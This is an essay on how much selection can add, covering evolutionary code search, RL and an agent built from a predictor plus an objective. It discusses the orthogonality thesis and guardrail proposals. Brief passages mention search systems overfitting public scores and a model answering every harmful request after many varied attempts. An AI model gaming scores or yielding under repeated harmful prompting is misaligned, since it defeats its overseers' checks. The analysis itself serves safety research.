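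Gains accumulate only if the score rewards partial progress. If only a row of all heads scored above zero, the copies would tie in every round and the row would drift at random.

Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies the same counting to a species in which two parents have 16 children. If the population is stable, only two of the 16 reproduce on average, so selection supplies 3 bits per generation. Part of this goes into repairing damage, because copying errors keep breaking working genes. If each child carries one new harmful mutation on average, distributed at random, about 37% of children have none, and keeping only those takes 1.44 bits. With an average of two mutations per child, it takes 2.9 bits, which leaves almost nothing for improvement. According to the essay, keeping a gene intact takes the same amount of selection whether the gene matters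 a lot or a little, so a larger set of genes needs more selection.

The physicist David MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), modeled a genome with G positions, each either right or wrong, in a population where the fitter half of the children survive. Each generation, the population gains about 1 bit with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes.

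The √G comes from the variation between individuals. If there are 10,000 positions and half are right on average, the number of right positions has a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the top half of individuals raises the average by about 40. Recombination mixes right positions from different survivors, which restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. Without recombination, the survivors' descendants soon resemble one another, and new variation arrives only a few mutations at a time. In MacKay's model, getting all 10,000 positions right takes about 250 generations with recombination and thousands without it.

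This is consistent with the limit on each selection. A child of two selected parents inherits the results of two selections, plus four more from its grandparents. The number of selections can double with each generation back, until the lines of ancestry overlap.

The estimate assumes that each position contributes to fitness independently of the others. Yudkowsky simulated a population with a high mutation rate and did not find the predicted growth with √G, but could not fully explain the simulation's behavior.

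### Evolutionary search with a language model

Random mutations are mostly harmful, so a generator that proposes sensible changes should need far fewer of them. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop:

1. A user supplies a function that runs a program and scores it, along with a starting program, which can be very crude.
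2. The system picks a parent program from its database, adds some other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually by replacing particular passages of the parent's code.
4. The system runs the new program, and can use easy tests to weed out poor programs before harder ones.
5. The new program and its score go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

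AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than required by the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or surpassed AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

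The effect of the feedback is hard to separate from that of the model that writes the changes. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better as the underlying model improves. A thousandfold reduction in samples is equivalent to about 10 bits of selection. The model can't account for all of this reduction, because AlphaEvolve also puts much more feedback in its prompts and can change whole files instead of a single function.

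*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this more directly. It compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, giving each a budget of $20 and using Gemini 2.5 models throughout. The first was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, and the second was plain best-of-N. The third sampled a batch of programs, showed the model a random subset of those that had run successfully, and asked for new ones, repeating this for a few generations.

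Best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the third method matched or beat it on six. The third method never favors high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model, so any advantage it has over best-of-N comes from letting the model build on working code. The researchers had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

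Long searches may still matter on some problems. One of the nine is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. Language models usually start this problem from scratch instead of extending a known arrangement, so repeated improvement should help. But AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

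Much of the improvement depends on how people set up the search. On a problem called the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt also help. ShinkaEvolve found the best published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with an expert's prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

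### What happens inside a search

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each with 100 rounds of changes. The best program typically descended from the starting one through only six changes on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. Most of the other changes did not lead to better programs.

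Even a short chain of changes raises the limit. If each change depended only on its parent, 100 rounds would contain about 1.2 billion possible chains of six changes, so selection could add up to 30 bits, compared with 6.6 for the best of 100 independent programs. The 30 bits are measured against the program the same model would produce after six unselected changes, which may already be much better than its first attempt.

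The runs used this opportunity inefficiently. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same chain. The most common changes adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. On the mathematical problems, ordinary numerical tuning could often replace the later rounds. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their settings with 24 evaluations each. Of the 15 tuned programs they compared with the run's final score, 13 matched or beat it.

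They also tested how much the records depended on luck. For 36 record-setting programs, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically reached 76% of its score. This suggests that the model and the prompt made much of the result likely. But the prompt contained the parent program, which already scored well, so 76% of the score could be much less than 76% of the *improvement*. In one case, the new programs reached 96% of the record by reverting to something like the parent.

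Repeated selection also creates more chances to be misled by a flawed score. In the programming contests, the systems optimized a public score, and the researchers then checked the winners on private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were checked on. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. OpenEvolve, another of the systems, gained 1,606 on the same problem.

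Newer systems have the generator do more work before selection. In AlphaEvolve, the model writes each change in one pass and can't test it first. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, NVIDIA's AVO (March 2026) replaces that step with a coding agent that can run its code and fix problems before submitting a change. The search then selects among candidates that have already been revised several times.

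### Putting high-scoring examples in the prompt

Feedback can also come from answers to other questions. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) starts with a collection of responses that a reward model scored highly. For each new question, it retrieves relevant examples, has the model rewrite them in the format and style the task needs, and adds the rewritten examples to the prompt. It then runs ordinary best-of-N. In tests on safety and mathematical reasoning, this gave better results for the same N and needed fewer draws to reach a given level of performance.

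Once the prompt is fixed, the draws are independent again, so the log N limit applies to the shift from the prompted model. The shift from the unprompted model can be larger. Suppose the examples raise the chance of a right answer from 0.1% to 1%. Reaching a 50% chance of at least one right answer then takes 69 draws instead of 693, a reduction of 3.3 bits. The reward model selects the examples, but the reduction depends on the language model's ability to apply their pattern to a new question.

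Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyze the limits of this kind of feedback. They treat a language model as a mixture of the kinds of authors in its training data. Their method adds each answer that scores above a threshold to the prompt for the next draw. As good answers accumulate in the prompt, the model becomes more likely to continue as a good author would.

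For example, suppose that 1% of the training text comes from authors who would solve a problem 10% of the time, and that the others would never solve it. A single draw succeeds 0.1% of the time. Once the prompt contains enough good answers, the model writes like the better authors and succeeds 10% of the time. No choice of examples can increase this gain of 6.6 bits per draw, because every answer still comes from one of the authors in the mixture. In general, feedback can multiply the success rate by at most 1 divided by the best authors' share of the mixture.

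Yu and colleagues prove that their method can beat best-of-N under this model, and it did so in their experiments. The ceiling depends on the assumption that earlier answers only reveal which author is writing. It doesn't apply in a program search, because the model can also use an earlier program as material, copying it and changing one part.

Feedback helps less when it comes from the model itself. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, a model criticizes its own attempt and tries again. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that both methods performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens, for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. When the same models chose the best of their own candidates, their choices were 8 to 17 percentage points less accurate than a majority vote. AlphaEvolve's evaluator, by contrast, runs the code and can return facts the model could not have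 predicted.

### Reinforcement learning as repeated selection

Training can build the change in proposals into the model's weights. In an idealized version, a model learns to imitate its own best-of-N outputs perfectly, and then the process repeats with the new model. After one round, a draw falls below quantile u of the original distribution with probability u^N. The best of N such draws falls below it with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). After T rounds the exponent is N^T, so a single draw from the final model is equivalent to the best of N^T draws from the original. With no ties,

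KL = T · log N − (1 − 1/N^T)

Eight rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-65,536, a shift of 10.1 nats. No round picks from more than four candidates per prompt.

Perfect imitation is unrealistic because a small batch contains no examples of very rare outputs. The model has to generalize from the winners it has seen, usually across many prompts. Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of change gradually, drawing each new batch from the updated model.

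This is how training could reach the 10 nats in the earlier comparison by OpenAI. To match that, best-of-N would need about 60,000 draws per answer, or 60 billion for a million answers. After a single training run, a trained model needs only one draw per answer.

The comparison covers only the size of the shift, not the quality of the result. The 10-nat figure also reflects the reward models of the time. Training could have moved the model further, but the reward model's errors made further movement harmful, so the main constraint was no longer the number of draws but the selector's accuracy. OpenAI hoped that better reward models and training methods would allow much larger shifts.

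### New abilities or likelier ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after training on math, coding and visual reasoning problems with checkable answers. The trained models had higher pass@k when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

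A made-up benchmark of two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 48% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 50% | 51% |

Training makes the model far better at problem A and a hundred times worse at problem B. With one attempt, the gain on A outweighs the loss on B. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only A.

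Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already generate the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) replied with a longer training run of more than 2,000 steps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a wide range of tasks. The trained model had higher pass@k than its base model on many of the tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But its pass@k at large k still fell on some math benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the problems follow a curriculum, usually from easier to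 harder.

Cumulative selection explains why a curriculum could matter. Suppose a hard problem requires four skills, and the base model applies each one correctly 3% of the time. It then solves the problem about once in 1.2 million attempts, so training on that problem alone would almost never produce a success to learn from. The model solves easier problems that need only one of these skills about once in 33 attempts. If training on them raises each skill to 90%, the model solves the hard problem about 66% of the time.

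The base model would have solved the hard problem in only 0.08% of batches of 1,024 attempts, so in a pass@k test the problem would appear to go from impossible to easy. Yet the base model already had every skill involved, so those who call this a new ability and those who don't can both be right about the same model. Saying that a solution is already in the base model's distribution means little without its probability, since a generator of random letters can also produce every proof. The crossing curves are good evidence that training can make some problems harder to solve, but they don't show that training never makes a solution practical to find. Large values of k also favor the base model where lucky guesses can succeed, as they can on many math benchmarks.

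### How many bits one scored attempt can teach

The slow start on hard problems also follows from how little information a pass/fail score carries. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its score carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1−p) · log₂(1−p)

bits, which is the entropy of the result. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and 0.011 bits when it is one in 1,000. A thousand attempts can therefore teach up to 1,000 bits at even odds but only about 11 bits at one in 1,000. A success on a one-in-a-million problem would carry 20 bits, but the average attempt on such a problem carries only 0.00002. A curriculum helps by keeping the odds closer to even.

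These figures are upper limits, since training may not extract all the information in a score. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before receiving a pass or a fail gets at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. A worked solution of the same length, at 2 bits of entropy per token, contains 20,000 bits. Most of those bits may concern wording, as Morris and colleagues argued, but the rest can include steps that the model would almost never have tried. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distillation can teach new patterns of reasoning.

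More detailed feedback raises the limit. A score with 1,000 equally likely levels carries about 10 bits, and an error message can carry more. This is one reason to put test results in the prompt, as AlphaEvolve does.

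## Whether a predictor plus an objective makes a capable agent

A good enough predictor could seemingly be turned into an agent for any purpose. The agent would forecast where each available plan leads, rank the plans by the chosen objective and carry out the best one. This is best-of-N selection with plans as the candidates, so the logarithmic limit applies, and the objective seems able to contribute very little.

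### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the thesis behind this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Nearly any level of intelligence could, on this view, in principle go with nearly any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. An agent could have all of that skill and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach, because a search for good plans can serve any goal. Bostrom adds in a footnote that this is a claim about logical possibility. It doesn't imply that giving a highly intelligent agent a particular goal would be easy.

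Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the remaining goals. For agents that people could build, he argues only that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little.

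Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that intelligent agents with arbitrary goals can exist, from a strong form, that pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. He imagines aliens who pay people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make many. They would need to predict how many paperclips a given policy would produce and find a policy that produces many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need to do the same.

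A predictor estimates what a given policy would produce. Finding a good policy also requires something that proposes policies, and the logarithmic limit matters at that step.

### An agent built from an Oracle

Armstrong describes an Oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including the consequences of decisions. Suppose someone connects it to a human-level AI with a goal G. The human-level AI queries the Oracle about the consequences of each possible action and takes the action that best serves G. Armstrong concludes that together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis would therefore have to deny that Oracles are possible.

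In general, a generator proposes N plans, the predictor forecasts their consequences, and the objective scores the forecasts. The predictor and objective together form the selector, so changing the goal requires changing only the scoring rule.

The generator, which proposes the actions, is easy to overlook. Armstrong writes that any superintelligence must be able to look ahead, design actions, predict their consequences and choose the best. In his version, the Oracle makes the predictions and a weaker, human-level AI designs the actions. The proposals therefore come from a system that is already intelligent and already pursuing G.

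Scientist AI, a current proposal for safer AI systems, divides the work in a similar way. According to *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold outside the predictor receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. For example, if the scaffold proposes installing a software patch, the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) assigns agency to audited scaffold code or to humans and leaves the design of a fully capable agent for other work, so the proposal doesn't settle how the scaffold would produce good plans.

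Blocking bad plans is much easier for such a system than finding rare good ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail that stops an action if, under any plausible reading of the safety rules, the chance of breaking them is too high. Selection can raise a plan's probability by at most a factor of N, but there is no limit to how far it can lower it. Suppose half of a scaffold's plans are harmful and the predictor recognizes all of them. If the scaffold proposes 20 plans, all of them will be harmful only about once in a million times, and the system can then decline to act. But if the scaffold proposes a brilliant plan once in a trillion attempts, 20 attempts raise the chance of finding one to only 20 in a trillion.

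The construction also assumes that the predictor has no goals of its own. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a question-answering model in a lasting relationship with the world is already an agent whose actions are text. Scientist AI uses a training method designed to remove any incentive for the predictor to influence events through its answers. The rest of this section assumes that the forecasts are honest, because the logarithmic limit poses a challenge even then.

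### The challenge

The argument against the construction runs as follows:

1. The objective affects the system only by picking one of N plans from a generator.
2. Picking one of N plans makes success at most N times as likely, so it adds at most log₂ N bits.
3. For many hard goals, a generator that ignores the goal succeeds so rarely that no practical N can make up the difference.
4. Therefore, if the system reliably achieves such a goal, its competence must lie mainly in where the plans come from.

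The second premise is a theorem, and it is very restrictive. A computer that had tested a billion plans per second since the Big Bang would have added fewer than 89 bits by selecting the best one.

The third premise also has a simple proof for some sets of goals. Take K goals such that no plan achieves more than one of them. Since the generator can't read the goal, its plans don't depend on which goal is set, and its chances of achieving each goal add up to at most 1. Selecting from N plans multiplies each chance by at most N, so the average success rate over the K goals is at most N/K. For example, let each goal be to type a particular string of 20 digits, which is easy for anyone who can read the goal. There are 10²⁰ such goals, so even with a perfect selector, the best of a million attempts succeeds on average at most once in 10¹⁴ times.

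This argument combines different sources. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* proves a logarithmic limit on the expected quality of the best proposal when the chooser is perfect and the generator's proposals aren't heavy-tailed, but it doesn't discuss orthogonality. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* makes the earlier argument about hiring and training, which concerns people's skills, not an AI's goals.

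Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from the impossibility of searching every answer, without using the limit on what selection can add. If each word of a 500-word answer comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, too many for any system to score. Language models avoid this problem by generating plausible continuations directly. They learned what is plausible from human writing, so Heylighen argues that they absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

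Someone who accepts the challenge could draw any of three conclusions:

- The construction fails, so a predictor and an objective can't make an agent that is capable at arbitrary goals.
- The construction works only when the proposals already suit the goal.
- The construction works for any goal in principle, but some goals cost far more than others.

### With enough draws, random plans will do

The construction can work with enough draws, because any generator that gives a successful plan a positive probability will then almost certainly produce one. Even a generator of random words would have a 63% chance of producing a particular 500-word answer within 10²⁰⁰⁰ draws. With unlimited draws, the predictor and the objective can find the best plan for any goal.

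Defenders of the thesis have used agents of this kind as examples. Armstrong cites AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives, though no computer could run it exactly. He also imagines a computer outside the universe that calculates the universe's future and advises an obedient agent inside. Yudkowsky points to formulas for agents that can optimize any goal given enormous computing power.

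These agents could never exist in the real world, as Heylighen would object. Armstrong replies that such an agent could be given the goal G and asked to design a smaller agent that could run in our world and would pursue G as well as possible. If it succeeds in the thought experiment, then a real agent with that design is possible, even though the designer isn't. Similarly, a short proof fits on a page even if finding it by typing at random might take longer than the age of the universe.

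The reply assumes that a good small agent exists. The designer would return the best agent that fits in our world, and for some goals the best might be poor. Armstrong answers that denying that a good one exists for some goal G has implausible consequences. For example, a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build an efficient agent for G would have to fail. This argument is persuasive for goals that people can understand, but it relies on what human designers could do, not on what a predictor could find by filtering random plans.

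*The Obliqueness Thesis* objects that arguments about ideal agents miss the real issue, because intelligence is only meaningful when computing power is limited. This is a fair criticism of drawing practical conclusions from AIXI. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it, since he claims only possibility in principle. But we can infer little from that about the systems people will build, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring that a hostile AI is likely from the claim that it is possible.

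### Telling the generator the goal

A language model's prompt can include the goal before the model proposes anything, so the first premise of the challenge is false. If a user prompts a model to type a particular string of 20 digits, the model copies it. The objective then shapes the proposals as well as the choice among them. The N/K limit no longer applies, because the model uses a different proposal distribution for each goal. The log N limit still holds, but it applies to how far selection shifts the output distribution from that of the prompted model.

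A prompt doesn't always bring out everything a model can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities toward a given goal. Most models could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger one. The models date from early 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. The result also doesn't show that models use their abilities less fully for strange goals than for familiar ones, since the gap appeared with ordinary tasks.

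Heylighen argues that a language model given a goal would still fill in the details according to human values. Suppose someone asks a very intelligent language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the best methods could turn living tissue into paperclips. He claims that the model would have zero probability of suggesting human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. On this view, each step in the plan has to be plausible by the standards of human writing, so the overall goal doesn't determine which steps the plan contains.

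This describes the typical plan reasonably well, but a probability of zero is too strong. Language models give almost every continuation some probability, unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely ones. In the data from Schaeffer and colleagues, one model answered every harmful request after enough varied attempts. What selection can find depends on how small the probability is. If a monstrous plan comes up once in 10³⁰ draws, best-of-N will not find it at any practical N, however highly the objective scores it. If it comes up once in 10,000 draws, best-of-1,000 with a paperclip-counting selector could return it nearly 10% of the time. Further training with a paperclip reward could also raise the probability.

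Heylighen also argues that a strict utility function would make a language model less creative and bring back the impossible search through 10²⁰⁰⁰ plans. Best-of-N avoids both problems. The objective ranks plans only after the generator has written them, so the generator can be as creative as before, and the selector scores only N plans. Heylighen adds that an agent could never list everything that might interfere with paperclip production, from rust and termites to sunspots. A factory owner can't either, but can still do well by dealing with the most likely problems.

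### Vegetables and slugs

Suppose a gardener has a language model that writes garden plans and a predictor that forecasts how each plan would turn out. The objective could be to grow as many vegetables as possible, which is the aim of most gardening advice, or to raise as many slugs as possible, which almost nobody wants. Gardening books contain plenty of facts about slugs, so suppose the predictor forecasts slug numbers as accurately as vegetable yields. The selector is then equally good for both goals.

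Each plan contains ten decisions, such as when to water and what to leave lying on the soil, and works only if all ten suit the goal. For simplicity, the decisions are independent and equally difficult. The first column of percentages is invented, and the rest follows from it:

| Goal and prompt | Chance that a decision suits the goal | One plan | Best of 1,000 plans | Best of 10 at each decision |
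|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 80% | 11% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Slugs, not in the prompt | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| Slugs, prompt helps a little | 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 0.6% | 75% |
| Slugs, prompt helps a lot | 70% | 2.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Choosing the best of 1,000 plans can add at most 10 bits in every row. It takes about 3 bits to raise a vegetable plan from its starting probability to certainty. For a slug plan, it takes 33 bits if the prompt doesn't mention slugs, because ordinary garden plans try to keep them away. The same selector with the same N will therefore reliably find a vegetable plan but almost never a slug plan.

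A good prompt cuts the 33 bits to about 5, and the difference between the goals nearly disappears. This seems likely for slugs, because books that advise gardeners to water in the morning and clear away old boards also reveal what slugs like. To raise more slugs, the model only has to reverse advice written by people who wanted fewer. Heylighen is right that human writing mixes knowledge with values, but a model may still be able to use the knowledge without the values.

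The row where the prompt helps only a little supports part of the challenge. In this row, the model interprets the request correctly but seldom makes suitable choices, so 1,000 complete plans almost never include one that works. Choosing among ten options at each decision raises the success rate to 75%, while the model writes only 100 decisions instead of 10,000. But this requires a predictor that can identify a suitable decision before the plan is complete.

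### Strange goals and unfamiliar steps

Many strange goals require only familiar steps. Armstrong notes that people's instrumental goals are far more varied than their final goals. People fill in forms, assemble cars and put sharks into tanks because they are paid or threatened. Someone who wanted to cover a desert in paperclips would need steel, machines, workers and transport, and human writing describes how to get all of them. A model could treat a bizarre final goal as an unusual job, much as people would if Yudkowsky's aliens paid them to pursue it.

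A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that models trained on human text have a limited kind of orthogonality, in that they are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible under their training data, which covers the goals people might have. This range is broad because people do many kinds of jobs for pay, but some goals could fall outside it. If a model can only imitate authors in its training data, as in the analysis by Yu and colleagues, no prompt can make it better at a goal than the best of those authors would be. Such a model could not achieve a goal that requires, at every step, choices that none of those authors would make.

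Familiar goals can require unfamiliar steps. Almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, but it might depend on chemistry that nobody has tried. A generator could be worse at finding that cure than at planning a slug farm. The number of draws needed depends on how likely the generator is to produce the necessary steps, and the popularity of the goal matters only because it affects that probability.

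The claim that proposals must already suit the goal is therefore true in a limited sense. For a good chance of success, the generator has to produce a successful plan at least about once in N draws, but it needn't share the goal or have any skill. In the earlier chess example, the generator picked legal moves at random and the selector supplied all the skill. A predictor and an objective can also make a very capable agent when there are few options and the forecasts are good. For example, a doctor choosing among 50 drugs could ask an Oracle about each one. The challenge is much stronger for a long plan with no useful signs of progress along the way.

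### What forecasts can and can't replace

A good predictor has a lot of competence that the bit count doesn't measure. To forecast what a factory design would produce, it has to model machines, workers and suppliers, and it can use the same knowledge for any goal. Its forecasts can also help build plans, because they can serve as a value function for any objective the system can express as a question. The system can then select at every step, or the generator can use the forecasts to revise its plans. Either can add far more than choosing once among N plans.

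Searching many steps ahead can still take a lot of computation. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* notes that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so if each extra step adds about the same benefit, the returns to more search are still logarithmic. With ten options at each step, a million forecasts cover every plan of six steps. A well-informed generator or a reliable value function could extend this to nearly 20 steps if it narrowed the options to two at each step without losing the good ones. Either would need knowledge relevant to the goal.

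A system with perfect forecasts can still fail to find an action that meets its objective, as with the earlier lock that opens for only one setting of its switches. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a fixed-length string that looks random, pose the same problem. If the goal is to find an input that produces a particular 256-bit output, the predictor can check each guess exactly, but the system still needs about 2²⁵⁶ guesses because no shortcut is known.

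The task is equally hard for everyone, so it isn't a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky uses a similar goal, involving a hash of the state of the whole universe, as an example of one that people couldn't achieve even if aliens paid them. Refuting his strong form of the thesis would require a goal that an agent pursues less well for its own sake than an equally intelligent agent would for pay. The logarithmic limit doesn't provide one, since it is the same for both agents. If the paid agent does better because its generator is given the goal, the other agent's designer can make the same change. The limit does count against a design that uses the goal only to select among outputs generated without access to the goal.

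### The price of a replaceable objective

The remaining conclusion, that strange goals can require more resources, has support that doesn't depend on best-of-N. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers could build a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a system can switch to any goal while it is running. A system with a separate world model, planner and reward function has both kinds, because someone can replace the reward function without changing the rest.

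Planning every action from scratch takes a lot of computation, so engineers train networks to choose actions directly, which takes much less for the goal they were trained on. But actions that are good for one reward may be very bad for another, and training on a single goal can leave the system without information that other goals would need. A system that could switch freely between goals would have to keep all of that information, most of which it might never use. *Orthogonality is expensive* concludes that full flexibility is neither the default nor the ideal.

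In the garden example, a working vegetable plan takes about 9 draws on average. A working slug plan takes about 35 if the prompt helps a lot, 170,000 if it helps a little, and 10 billion if the prompt doesn't mention slugs. The slug plan therefore takes from about 4 to a billion times as many draws, depending only on how well the generator responds to the goal. Someone who wanted many slug farms could also train the model on successful slug plans, and do most of the computation only once.

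Whether such a system counts as orthogonal depends partly on whether we measure program length or running time. *The Obliqueness Thesis* interprets the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as implying that an agent's program is about as long as a description of its intelligence plus a description of its goal. The predictor-plus-objective design easily passes this test, because switching the goal from vegetables to slugs changes only a short scoring rule. It can fail badly on running time, because the same change can multiply the number of draws by a billion.

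*The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects the strong form for other reasons, one of which affects this construction however large N is. As agents become more intelligent, they may describe the world in new concepts, and goals stated in the old concepts may not translate neatly. The objective can score a forecast only if it can identify what it is meant to measure, such as slugs. If the predictor describes the future as an arrangement of particles, someone must specify which arrangements are slugs. A predictor that answers in ordinary language could count the slugs itself, but its answer might be arbitrary for creatures unlike any that exist today. Armstrong sets this problem aside by considering only goals that an agent can measure.

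Better generators could make strange goals easier or harder to reach relative to ordinary ones. Suppose further training raises the model's chance of a suitable decision from 80% to 95% for vegetables and from 30% to 60% for slugs. Slug plans would then take about 100 times as many draws as vegetable plans, down from 18,000 times. If training helped only with vegetables, the ratio would grow to about 100,000. The outcome depends on whether models learn skills they can apply to any request, or mainly the habits of people with ordinary goals.
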